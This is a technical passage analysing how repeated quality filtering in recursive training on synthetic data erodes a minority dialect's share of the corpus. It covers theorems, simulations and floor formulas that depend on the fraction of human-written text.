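*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest theoretical result for a filtered loop. It considers institutions such as hospitals and banks, which may have little data of their own and cannot share it. Such an institution might compare synthetic data with its own records and keep what looks most similar. But its records cover only part of the population, so the check also rejects valid data of kinds that are rare in those records. A quality filter that uses standard text as its reference could similarly reject valid dialect writing.

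Qiao and colleagues add a filter to Kazdan and colleagues' bell-curve setting, in which unfiltered accumulation preserves most of the variance. In each round, the filter keeps a fixed fraction of the model's generated candidates, those closest to a preferred point, and adds them to the pool. They prove that the pool's mean then moves to the preferred point and its variance falls to zero, which meets their definition of model collapse, even though the original data stays in the pool.

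The proof compares the new batch with the pool. Selected candidates are less spread out than the pool they came from, and in round t they make up 1/t of the enlarged pool. The expected variance after round t is therefore at most

(1 − ψ/t) × the variance before it,

where ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the spread the selection removes. Multiplying these factors together gives a variance that falls at least as fast as t^−ψ, a power law. In the dialect recursion, 1 − r plays the role of ψ. Without a filter, the loss in round t is proportional to 1/t² instead, and the product of the factors stays above zero.

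This covers the expected variance. To extend it to individual runs, Qiao and colleagues divide the actual variance by the product of the factors. This ratio is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. A supermartingale that cannot go below zero always converges to a finite value, so the variance shrinks at the rate of the product in almost every run.

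For example, in one dimension, if the preferred point is the mean and the filter keeps the half of the candidates nearest to it, the kept half has only 14% of the candidates' variance, so ψ is 0.86. Once the pool contains 100 batches, about 2% of the original variance is left.

The theorem makes the fairly strong assumptions that the data follow a bell curve and that the process starts and stays near the preferred point. If the point is far away, the selected candidates lie off to one side, and adding them to the pool can increase its spread for a while. The theorem also assumes that the filter keeps the same fraction of each batch, however uniform the batches become, whereas a filter with a fixed cutoff might reject less and less. Lower variance doesn't necessarily mean a smaller dialect share, because a pool could lose variance as its standard documents become more alike, with no change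 in how many dialect documents it contains.

The simulation ran in ten dimensions for 300 rounds, with batches of 100, 300 and 500 and a filter that kept only the best-scoring 5% of candidates. Under replacement without selection, larger batches slowed the loss of variance considerably, as expected if chance causes the loss. With selection, batch size made almost no difference under either replacement or accumulation. Accumulation slowed the collapse, but the variance still dropped rapidly at first and then kept falling slowly.

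A later test used data that does not follow a simple bell curve. After 200 rounds, the spread was between 95% and 104% of its original value with accumulation and no selection, between 1.5% and 14% with accumulation and selection, and practically zero with replacement and selection.

One of these datasets was a mixture of clusters of unequal size, which makes it the nearest analogue of a corpus with a dialect minority. After 200 rounds, the smallest cluster had the following shares:

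| Scheme | Batches of 100 | Batches of 300 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 27.9% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Accumulation with selection | 16.5% | 16.9% | 15.9% |
| Replacement | 0% | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| Replacement with selection | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Under accumulation, selection reduced the smallest cluster's share by between a fifth and two fifths, but the cluster was still present after 200 rounds. With batches of 500, the cluster did worse under accumulation with a biased filter than under replacement with no filter, so the filter's bias harmed it more than discarding all the old data did. With batches of 100, it did worse under replacement, where chance alone eliminated it.

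These shares come from individual clusters of points and a filter based on distance, so they cannot confirm the rate n^−(1−r) for dialects. They are consistent with the general pattern that accumulation slows the loss of a minority without cancelling the filter's bias.

### The same effect in images and news summaries

Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators on three datasets, including CIFAR-10 (ten categories of object) and CelebA (photographs of faces). They trained the first model on 50,000 real images. In each later round they generated 200,000 images, added the best 50,000 to a pool and trained the next model on a random 50,000 from that pool. The pool contained only synthetic images, so this was a harsher test than accumulation with human data.

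In one run, the filter kept the images closest to the average of real airplane pictures. Airplanes quickly dominated the training set, and the other nine categories' shares shrank. A filter trained only on standard text is a less extreme case, since most quality filters let some dialect through.

In the other runs, the reference images were a heavily skewed sample instead of a single category. The table gives results after ten rounds for two of the datasets. Image error is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones. Coverage is the fraction of real images that fall within the range of the model's output.

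| How the filter chose images | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 coverage | Faces error | Faces coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the reference average | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| References from ten parties combined | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

Both filters with a skewed reference did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 but better on faces. The researchers suggest that faces are so similar in structure that even a skewed sample represents them reasonably well. Whether a biased reference makes filtering harmful therefore depends largely on how much the neglected groups differ from the reference. It is unclear how this applies to dialects, because a dialect shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the standard variety but differs in the features that a filter may penalise.

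The last row of the table shows the researchers' proposed remedy, in which ten parties jointly scored the generated images against all their reference sets without showing each other the raw data. This gave the best results on both datasets. The ordinary filters also did better than random choice when the reference sets were representative from the start. The damage therefore came from unrepresentative reference sets, and filtering itself could still be useful.

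Their one language experiment tested topics. They repeatedly fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on English news summaries from the XLSum dataset. The filter kept the generated summaries that had the most word overlap with reference summaries of technology news. Models trained on the filtered summaries did worse on other topics than models trained on a random selection, and the gap appeared early and persisted in later rounds.

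The researchers say they did not intend this as a comprehensive test of language models. It measured how well the models performed on neglected topics, not how often they wrote about them, so it bears more on understanding than on share. A dialect version would need reference summaries in standard English, a training set with a known proportion of dialect text, and a count of dialect documents in every round.

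## When repeated filtering stops cutting and when it cuts faster

The slow decline under accumulation depends on r staying the same in every round. This assumes that a new document's chance of passing is determined only by its variety, and not by whether the model learned from text that had already passed the filter. Many filters don't work that way. The table shows what a 10% dialect share becomes after ten rounds with a constant r and with four other designs. All figures are calculated from invented pass rates.

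| Filter | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant r of 0.8 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Fixed threshold, and text modelled on passing text passes | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| Best-scoring half of each batch | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Noisy filter applied to the whole pool every round | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter retrained every round, with r falling as the dialect gets rarer | 0.007% | 6.5% |

### A fixed threshold can stop cutting after one round

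Suppose a filter keeps every document that scores above a fixed cutoff. In the 1,000-document example, 720 of the 900 standard documents and 64 of the 100 dialect documents pass, so the dialect share falls from 10% to 8.2%. Under replacement, the next model trains on text with this mix. If it reproduces the distribution of scores as faithfully as the mix of varieties, everything it writes also scores above the cutoff. The filter then removes nothing, and the dialect share stays at 8.2%.

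Accumulation leads to the same share more slowly. The human text in the pool still includes documents that would fail the filter, so models keep writing some like them and the filter keeps removing those. The text that passes always has a dialect share of 64/784, or 8.2%, and the pool's share falls toward that figure. If the developer had already applied the same filter to the human text, the share would not change during the loop.

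*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model trained only on selected output converges to its starting distribution restricted to the highest-scoring items. If the only scores are pass and fail, those items are all the documents that pass, in their original proportions.

The dialect itself can change even when its share of the corpus is stable. Suppose half of the 100 dialect documents are full of marked features such as habitual "be", and the filter keeps 24 of those and 40 of the milder ones. Marked dialect falls from 5% of the corpus to 3.1%, while mild dialect rises from 5% to 5.1%. In the worst case, the 36 rejected documents include every one that uses habitual "be", so the construction disappears from the filtered text even though the dialect share is still 8.2%.

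### Fresh variation keeps a fixed filter cutting

A model trained only on text that passed the filter can still write text that fails it. Suppose that from the second round on, 95% of new standard documents pass but only 90% of new dialect ones do. Then r is 0.947 in those rounds, and under replacement the dialect share falls to 5.2% after ten rounds, which is much better than 1.2%, but the share now keeps falling.

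How much text a filter removes when it is applied again probably depends on the kind of filter. A model that has never seen a blocklisted word is unlikely to write it. A quality score adds up thousands of small cues, so its boundary is less obvious and new text is more likely to fail.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an extreme version in which the model learns only an average from the accepted data and adds full-strength noise in every round. In the simplest setting, a model generates numbers from a bell curve, the filter (called a "verifier" in the paper) accepts those within fixed limits, and the mean of the accepted numbers becomes the centre of the next model's curve.

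For example, let the true mean be 0.5, the standard deviation 1 and the limits −1 and 1. In the first round, 31% of the numbers are too high and only 7% are too low, so the accepted ones average 0.14. The next model spreads its numbers around 0.14 with the same standard deviation of 1, so about a third of them fall outside the limits again. The mean moves to 0.04, then 0.01, and settles at zero, the midpoint of the limits. Even then, the verifier still rejects a third of the numbers, but equally many on each side. In the fixed-threshold example, by contrast, the verifier had nothing more to reject because the model had learned the whole distribution, including where it ended.

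With limits of −2 and 2, the mean goes from 0.5 to 0.38, 0.29 and 0.22 and also ends at zero, so the strictness of the verifier changes only how fast it gets there.

Yi and colleagues train each model only on the latest batch. If the developer kept all the batches, the same calculation with the stricter limits would put the mean at about 0.10 after ten rounds and 0.02 after a hundred. Accumulation slows the movement a great deal, but the mean still ends up at zero instead of the true value.

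Their main theorem extends this to linear regression. Let θ* be the true weights and θc the verifier's centre, the weights that it treats as correct. The distance between the two is the verifier's bias. It accepts a data point with features x and outcome y if

|y − x·θc| ≤ R‖x‖ + σc,

where a smaller R makes it stricter and σc allows for noise. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model's weights and θc is at most

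ρ^(2k) · D₀ + dσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ,

summed over j from 0 to k − 1. Here D₀ is the expected squared distance at the start, d is the number of features, σ² is the noise variance and nⱼ is the number of accepted points per direction in round j. The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a stricter verifier makes it smaller. With ρ = 0.8, ten rounds reduce the first term to 1.2% of D₀. The second term is sampling noise, which vanishes if the batches grow without limit. The model therefore converges to θc wherever the truth lies.

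Unlike accumulation alone, a verifier pulls a drifting model back, but towards the verifier's own centre. If that centre contains less dialect than people write, the verifier pulls the model towards too little dialect.

Early rounds of filtering can still improve the model, because when the first model had little real data to learn from, the benefit of removing noise can outweigh the verifier's bias for a while. A mildly biased verifier therefore gives early gains that later level off or reverse, while a strongly biased one makes the model worse throughout. In a simulation with a bias of 1 and batches growing from 100 to 5,500 points over 60 rounds, the weights converged to the verifier's centre, faster when the verifier was stricter.

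Most quality filters have only a lower cutoff. Yi and colleagues prove that in the bell-curve setting, such a one-sided filter pushes the mean away from the cutoff without limit. But the movement soon becomes tiny, falling from 0.29 standard deviations per round when the mean is one standard deviation above the cutoff to 0.004 when it is three above. If dialect features lower a document's score, they could become rarer as average scores rise, but with a one-sided filter most of that loss would come early.

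The amount of fresh variation also depends on how developers sample and train. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) shows that training a language model on its own output causes no change on average if the developer samples exactly from the model's probabilities. The standard version of the experiment used top-p sampling at 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens, and trained on each answer twice. The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely its choices are spread, fell by 60% in four rounds. It stayed flat with exact sampling and a single training pass. When entropy falls, a filter rejects fewer unusual documents because the model writes fewer of them, so the drop in rejections does not help preserve a dialect.

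### Keeping the best-scoring fraction always removes something

Developers often set the cutoff as a percentile. *DataComp-LM* (2024), for example, scores web documents with a classifier and keeps the top 10%. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a similar rule that keeps the best-scoring 10% of tokens. A developer who computes the cutoff once and reuses it has a fixed threshold. If the developer recomputes it for every batch, the filter always discards the worst-scoring part, however good the batch is.

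Suppose again that scores follow bell curves, with dialect text averaging 0.3 standard deviations lower, and that the filter keeps the best half of each batch. Even if new text exactly reproduces the scores of the text it replaces, the second round under replacement keeps only the top quarter of the original distribution, and the third keeps the top eighth. The dialect share falls from 10% to 7.9% after the first round, 6.9% after the second and 6.2% after the third. After ten rounds, only the top 1/1,024 of the distribution is left, and the dialect share is 3.7%. With a fixed cutoff, the share would have stayed at 7.9% after the first round.

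Under accumulation, lower-scoring text stays in the pool, which keeps the filter's cutoff lower than it would be under replacement. When each batch is as large as the human corpus, the second batch comes from the top third of the original score range, the third batch from the top quarter, and the tenth from the top eleventh. After ten rounds, dialect still makes up 6.9% of the pool.

In the long run, only the highest-scoring text remains. The theorem on curated data also implies this for graded scores. With these bell curves, almost all of that text is standard, so the dialect share tends to zero. Qiao and colleagues' theorem assumes the same kind of rule.

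### Early gains in digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed limits, but their two experiments with generative models used best-fraction rules. In the first, they trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The verifier was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images that the classifier scored as most real and retrained the autoencoder on those.

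With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) improved quickly and then levelled off. The best retrained model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on the real images. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and in some cases the distance stopped improving early or got worse.

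A second measure, the negative evidence lower bound, is a loss that reflects how well the model accounts for real test images. As the theory predicts, it improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. After 50 rounds it was about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round changed how fast the loss improved at first but hardly changed its final value. The images meanwhile kept getting sharper, so someone checking only their appearance would have missed the decline.

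The researchers selected the top 10% separately for each digit, because otherwise the easiest digits to generate would have dominated. This kept the ten digits in balance, so the experiment could not show a minority category losing its share.

In their language experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, on an eighth of XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The model then summarised the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones, measured by ROUGE-1. Over 15 rounds, the ROUGE-1 score on test articles rose and then stabilised, while without filtering it fluctuated around its starting value. The gain was small, since the score axis on their conference poster runs only from 0.145 to 0.165.

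This verifier had a human summary of every article to compare with, but a web-scale quality filter has no such reference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a well-informed filter can help than that a biased filter eventually does harm.

### Filtering the stored text again

So far, we have assumed that text stays in the pool once it enters. Developers may instead refilter the whole pool before every training run. If the filter is deterministic, such as a fixed word list, refiltering removes nothing more, because a document that passed once passes every time.

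A noisy filter may reject a document in any round, even if it kept that document before. Suppose it keeps a random 80% of standard documents and 64% of dialect ones each time. Because old and new text are both filtered, the ratio of dialect to standard documents in the whole pool is multiplied by 0.8 every round, as it is under replacement. After ten rounds, the dialect share is 1.2%. About one of the 100 human dialect documents is left, along with about 97 of the 900 standard ones. Accumulation loses its advantage because repeated filtering discards most of the human data.

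OpenAI once made a filter random on purpose. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the company kept a web document if a random number from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 minus the document's quality score. With the published formula and setting, the chance of passing is

(2 − score)^−9.

A document with a score of 0.95 passes the filter 64% of the time, one with 0.92 passes 50% of the time, and one with zero passes 1 time in 512. The aim was to include some documents unlike the reference text, which can help unusual writing in a single pass. But if the developer applied the filter to the same text repeatedly, even the 0.03 gap between the first two scores would act as an r of 0.78 each time. A higher exponent also makes the filter harsher. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that a rebuilt version discarded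 41% of documents at an exponent of 1 and 93% at an exponent of 8.

Newer filters can be noisy without being designed to be. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that language models used as judges rate the same text inconsistently from run to run, even with identical prompts and settings. A trained classifier usually gives a document the same score every time, but retraining it can change the verdict. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), toxicity classifiers that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 34% of statements. They disagreed more often on statements about race (38%) than on misogynistic or misandrist ones (20%).

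All versions agreed on the other 66% of statements, so these verdicts are not independent. If a developer filters the pool with a newly trained version every round, the losses from stored text should taper off once only documents that every version accepts are left. Suppose every version accepts half of the dialect documents and 70% of the standard ones. The human part of the pool would then settle at 50 dialect documents out of 680, or 7.4%.

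### Retraining the filter on the current pool

A developer may also retrain the filter on the current pool. As the dialect becomes rarer there, a retrained perplexity filter, for example, could assign dialect text higher perplexity and reject more of it, which would lower r.

No one seems to have measured how strongly r depends on the dialect share. Suppose, for illustration, that r starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 every time the share halves. Under replacement, the share is 2.2% after five rounds and 0.007% after ten, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% for a constant r. Under accumulation, the share changes slowly, so the feedback also builds up slowly. The share is 6.5% after ten rounds and about 3.4% after a hundred, compared with 6.8% and 4.5% for a constant r.

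Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a similar feedback loop among users. They simulated a classifier that served two equally large groups about equally well and retrained it on the data of those who stayed. Chance made one group slightly smaller, the next classifier then fitted that group slightly worse, and more of its members left. After 500 rounds, the smaller group's data had almost disappeared. A small disturbance was therefore enough to destroy the initial balance.

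They also trained autocomplete systems on tweets with different proportions of African American English and asked crowdworkers whether they would keep using them. In a simulation based on the answers, training that gave extra weight to poorly predicted text raised retention of the minority group from 70% to 85%. The simulation modeled users leaving, not a filter rejecting text, so the effect on filtering may not be the same size.

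People who select a model's outputs may also change their standards. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. They prove that if the model is trained only on the outputs these users select, an item with a large enough head start eventually becomes the model's only output.

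Retraining does not always work against a minority. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, consider a classifier retrained every round to separate human text from synthetic text. If it rejects a fraction e₁ of human text and accepts a fraction e₂ of synthetic text, filtering multiplies the odds that a document is human by (1 − e₁)/e₂. With error rates of 10% and 30%, a half-human batch becomes 75% human. If models write less dialect than people do, dialect features suggest that a person wrote the text. The classifier might then favour dialect documents more as models write fewer of them, which would push r above 1.

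A developer can also train a filter to counteract drift. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a filter to select data that pulls the model's estimates back towards those from a trusted sample. They report that this prevents collapse in simulations with simple distributions. Such a filter would protect a dialect only if the trusted sample contained enough of the dialect.

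Developers could check the direction of the feedback by scoring the same human-written dialect and standard documents with every new version of the filter. A falling r on this fixed set would show the problem before the dialect share had fallen much. This early warning matters most under accumulation, where the early losses look almost the same as with a constant r.

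## What can hold the share above zero

Under a constant filter bias, keeping the old data slows a dialect's decline but does not stop it, because nothing pushes the share back up. New human text can do this. If people write a fixed fraction of the text added in every round, the dialect's share settles above zero, at the same level whether the developer keeps the old data or discards it.

How far the dialect's share stays above zero depends on the filter's bias and on how much synthetic text the developer adds for each human document. A less biased filter, a dialect quota or synthetic dialect text can raise the share further, though a higher share does not always mean more authentic dialect.

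### Where the floor lies

Let h be the human inflow, the fraction of each round's new text that people wrote. Suppose that this text enters unfiltered and has the same dialect share, p0, as the original corpus. The rest is model output that has passed a filter with relative pass rate r. If the model trained on text with a dialect share of p, the new batch has a share of

h·p0 + (1 − h)·q, where q = r·p / (r·p + 1 − p).

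The share stops changing when the new batch has the same share as the text the model trained on. For a small share, q is nearly r·p, so the condition is p = h·p0 + (1 − h)·r·p. Solving for p gives

floor ≈ h·p0 / (1 − (1 − h)·r).

With p0 = 10%, r = 0.8 and h = 0.2, this is 0.02/0.36, or 5.6%, and the exact equation gives 5.7%. A new batch of 1,000 documents then contains about 57 in dialect, 20 by people and 37 by the model.

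The same formula can be rearranged as

floor ≈ p0 / (1 + (1 − r) · (1 − h)/h).

Here (1 − h)/h is the number of synthetic documents per human document. With four synthetic documents for each human one and a bias (1 − r) of 0.2, the floor is p0/1.8. The table gives exact floors for a dialect that makes up 10% of human text. The last column uses the value calculated for C4's word list.

| Human inflow | r = 0.95 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.62 |
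|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.6% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Each combination of h and r has only one floor, and the share moves towards it from any starting point. Even a dialect that has vanished from the models' output would come back, because the human text reintroduces it.

Replacement here means that each model trains only on the latest batch of human and synthetic data. Accumulation and replacement differ in speed but lead to the same floor, because a pool's average also stops changing when new batches match it. The next table uses h = 0.2, r = 0.8 and equally large batches.

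| Rounds | Replacement | Accumulation | Accumulation without human inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 6.1% | 2.9% |

Under accumulation, the pool has to grow about sevenfold to halve the share's remaining distance to the floor. Keeping the old data therefore still helps a dialect for a very long time, but the inflow determines its final share.

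Several of the assumptions are generous. Developers usually filter human text too, and using the same filter on it lowers the floor from 5.7% to 4.6%. If each model also writes the dialect at only half the odds in its training set, r is effectively 0.4 for the synthetic part. With unfiltered human text, the training share then settles at 3.0%, and the dialect makes up about 1.5% of the model's own output.

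However, the inflow limits the damage from a filter that grows harsher as the dialect gets rarer. With the illustrative feedback from the previous section, where r falls by 0.1 every time the share halves, the floor is about 4.5%. Even if the filter rejected every synthetic dialect document, the human text alone would keep the floor at h·p0, or 2%.

The formula also applies to parts of a dialect, which can have different floors. Suppose half of the dialect documents are full of marked features and have an r of 0.5, while the milder half have an r of 0.95. With h = 0.2, the marked documents fall from 5% of the corpus to about 1.7%, while the mild ones fall from 5% to only about 4.2%. The total is close to the 5.7% in the main example, but most of the remaining dialect is mild.

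### A fixed fraction of human text, not a fixed amount

The floor falls to zero if h does. For small h, it is roughly h·p0/(1 − r), so halving h halves the floor. Adding the same amount of human text every round alongside ever larger synthetic batches therefore does not hold the share above zero, because h shrinks toward zero.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion for loops without a filter. Hardt assumes that each model exactly reproduces the distribution of its training text, with no sampling error. Human text then has no gap from the human distribution, and the latest model's text has the gap that model already had. Mixing the two shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 − h, so after t rounds

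gap = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)···(1 − hₜ) × starting gap.

The gap between how often a model writes a dialect and how often people do disappears if the human fractions of the training data add up to infinity, even if they shrink towards zero. For example, suppose the model writes the dialect 5% of the time and people write it 10% of the time. If human text makes up 1/2 of the training data in one round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, after 99 rounds the gap is a hundredth of its original size and the model is at 9.95%. If the fractions are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite. The gap then never shrinks below half its original size, so the model never gets past 7.5%.

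Hardt proves a similar condition for accumulation. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 minus the new human text's share of the enlarged pool, and the gap disappears only if these shares add up to infinity. Their sum is infinite when every round adds the same amounts of human and synthetic text, but recovery is slow. At h = 0.2, the pool has to grow 32-fold to halve the gap, whereas replacement halves it in about three rounds. If the pool starts at 1,000 documents and doubles every round, and only 100 of the new documents each round are human, about 90% of the gap never closes.

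A filter breaks the result because it adds a second force. For a small share under replacement, the change in one round is

h·(p0 − p) − (1 − h)·(1 − r)·p.

Human text pulls the share up towards p0, and the filter pulls it down towards zero. In Hardt's setting r is 1, so there is no downward pull, and even a very weak upward pull eventually brings the share to p0. With r = 0.8, the downward pull stays strong while the upward one fades. If the human fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the dialect share falls to about 0.5% after 99 rounds and continues towards zero.

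Not every filter would have this effect. Hardt's models learn which token follows each context, so changing how often contexts appear doesn't affect the replacement result, as long as none disappears. A dialect filter also changes what follows a context. After filtering, a smaller fraction of the sentences that begin with "he" continue with a habitual "be", so the next model learns a lower probability for that continuation.

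### Selection with human data in the mix

Two theoretical papers study loops in which people select outputs and the developer mixes in human data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* bases its model of selection on image generators that offer several pictures for a prompt. The user picks one, and higher-scoring pictures are more likely to be picked. When a model trains only on the picked outputs, the average score (on an exponential scale) rises each round at least in proportion to the variance of the scores, until only the highest-scoring outputs are left.

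With human data in every round, the researchers prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the human distribution. They measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If λ is the number of synthetic items per human item, the divergence never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The theorem requires λ to be below 1/(K − 1), so more than half of the data must be human if users choose between two outputs, and more than three quarters if they choose among four.

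This bound protects a minority dialect less than it seems to. With K = 2 and 75% human data, it allows a divergence of up to 0.405. A model that drops a 10% dialect completely but otherwise matches human text has a divergence of −ln(0.9), or 0.105, so the bound does not rule out the dialect's disappearance. The dialect persists because human text makes up 75% of every training set, which guarantees it a share of at least 7.5%.

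The researchers also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and selected images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to any category. The score was not designed to favour particular categories, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, so the ten categories became increasingly unequal when the researchers trained only on selected images. When two thirds of the data was real, the categories stayed roughly equal. Average confidence still rose before levelling off, so the real data did not cancel all the benefit of selection.

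Wei and colleagues let users' tastes drift towards the model's output and prove that, with enough human data, the loop approaches a single stable outcome from any starting point. They also give a formula for this outcome when users choose among very many outputs and their tastes stay fixed. If each dialect document has a weight of r and each standard document a weight of 1, the formula becomes the exact floor equation.

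The theorem sets a strict condition on the amount of human data. Even if users choose at random, human data must exceed five sixths of the total. With choices as sharp as those in the experiments, fewer than one item in ten billion could be synthetic. The researchers say that the constants are worst-case values, and their image experiments were stable with far more synthetic data.

In one of those experiments, simulated users initially preferred airplanes. With purely synthetic data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the generated images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When half the data was real, they levelled off at around 50%. With 90% real data, all ten categories stayed close to 10%. At that same 90% level, a run in which users initially preferred cats ended with nearly the same distribution.

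The researchers repeated this with GPT-2 and news articles on four topics. When users preferred sports and the model trained only on selected output, more than 90% of its articles were about sports by the tenth round. Including human articles in the training data prevented this, but the topic shares fluctuated instead of settling smoothly. Even when GPT-2 trained only on human articles, split equally among the four topics, it did not write about them equally often. A minimum share in the training data therefore may not guarantee the same minimum in the output.

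### Giving human text more weight

A developer who cannot get more human text can give the existing text more weight. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) calculates the best weight for the human data in a loop without a filter. In each round, the developer collects n new human data points, generates m synthetic ones from the latest model and discards everything older. The human batch gets weight w and the synthetic batch gets 1 − w.

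In their simplest case the model learns an average. Let V be the expected squared error of an average over n human points, and let k = n/m, so that sampling m synthetic points adds an error of kV. The synthetic batch also carries over the previous model's error, E. In the long run the error has to reproduce itself:

E = w²·V + (1 − w)²·(E + k·V).

Solving for E gives

E = V · (w² + (1 − w)²·k) / (2w − w²).

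The error is smallest at w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, w is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He et al. find the same weight for a broad class of regression models and for estimating a distribution without assuming its shape, when the batches are large.

Pooling the data without reweighting is never optimal in this model, but it is only slightly worse than the best weighting when the human and synthetic batches are equal in size. The long-run error is then 0.667V with pooling, 0.618V with the best weight, and V with only the new human data. When there are four synthetic points per human one, pooling gives human data a weight of 0.2, and the error is 0.56V. The best weight is 0.39, which reduces the error to 0.39V.

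This weight replaces h in the floor formula. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.39 would raise the floor for a 10% dialect from 5.7% to 7.7% at r = 0.8. But 0.39 is the best weight for synthetic data whose only flaw is random error. If a filter has also removed dialect text from the synthetic data, a higher weight on human text brings the dialect share closer to p0 but makes less use of the synthetic data. The best compromise would depend on how much the developer values preserving the dialect share and using the synthetic data.

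The inflow of human text does not have to be new. If a developer drew 20% of every training set from the original human corpus and the rest from filtered synthetic text, the floor would again be 5.7%, even if nobody wrote another document. Under ordinary accumulation the same human documents remain available, but their weight in training shrinks as the pool grows. But repeating them adds no new examples of the dialect, so a model could reproduce the dialect's share while learning the dialect from a very small sample.

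Developers can do this only if they know which documents people wrote. He and colleagues suggest using watermarks (hidden statistical marks in generated text) or software that detects machine writing. Recording each document's source when it enters the pool would be more reliable, where possible.

### Correcting the filter

The second version of the floor formula shows that halving the filter's bias, 1 − r, has the same effect as halving the number of synthetic documents per human one. In the main example, raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the floor from 5.7% to 7.3%. To get the same result from human text alone, the developer would have to increase the human fraction from 20% to 33%.

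If a pipeline has several filters, the harshest one deserves attention first. For example, a word list with r = 0.62 and a quality filter with r = 0.9 would give an overall r of 0.56 and a floor of 3.7% at h = 0.2. Correcting the word list would raise the floor to 7.3%, while correcting the quality filter would raise it only to 4.0%.

A developer can correct a scoring filter by using a separate cutoff for each variety. In the earlier bell-curve example, where dialect scores averaged 0.3 standard deviations lower, lowering the dialect cutoff by the same amount would make the pass rates equal. But the developer would need a classifier to decide which cutoff applies, and the one that researchers have used for African American English often mistakes lists of search terms for dialect, so a lower cutoff would also admit more of those lists.

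Developers could instead add good dialect writing to the reference text that a filter learns from. This might help, since in image experiments by Qiao and colleagues, filters that combined reference sets from ten parties gave better results than filters with a single skewed set. No one seems to have tested either correction on dialects in a retraining loop.

A correction is unlikely to be exact, and small errors do lasting damage in a loop without human inflow. At r = 0.98 the dialect still declines towards zero, though extremely slowly, and at r = 1.05 it gradually takes over. With 20% human text, the same errors are fairly harmless. At r = 1.05, for example, a 10% dialect settles at 12.1%. An exactly fair filter without inflow would stop the decline but would not restore what the dialect had already lost.

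### Reserving a quota for the dialect

A developer can also set the dialect's share directly, for example by selecting more dialect for the human part of each batch. To hold the overall share at 10% with h = 0.2 and r = 0.8, dialect must make up 17.3% of the human text. With h = 0.05, it must make up 45%. If h is below 0.02, even human text written entirely in dialect would not be enough.

Wei and colleagues tested a quota of this kind on images. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, although simulated users preferred airplanes. Images in these four categories cost more to collect in their set-up, so they calculated the cheapest mix of real images that would guarantee the target. The table shows the results after 20 rounds.

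| Real images | Fraction of training data | Cost per round | Shares of the four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| All ten categories equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| Calculated mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The calculated mix reached the target with about two thirds of the resources used by the equal mix that also reached it. Each protected category made up 24.3% of the real images, and real images made up 33% of the data, so each category's real images were 8% of the data. This guaranteed each category at least that share, even if selection removed all of its synthetic images.

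The mix also has a weakness, because it contained almost no real images outside the four protected categories and none of birds, cats, deer or dogs. Under the floor formula, a category has a floor of zero if users do not favour it and it receives no human examples. A quota for a few named dialects could similarly harm dialects left off the list.

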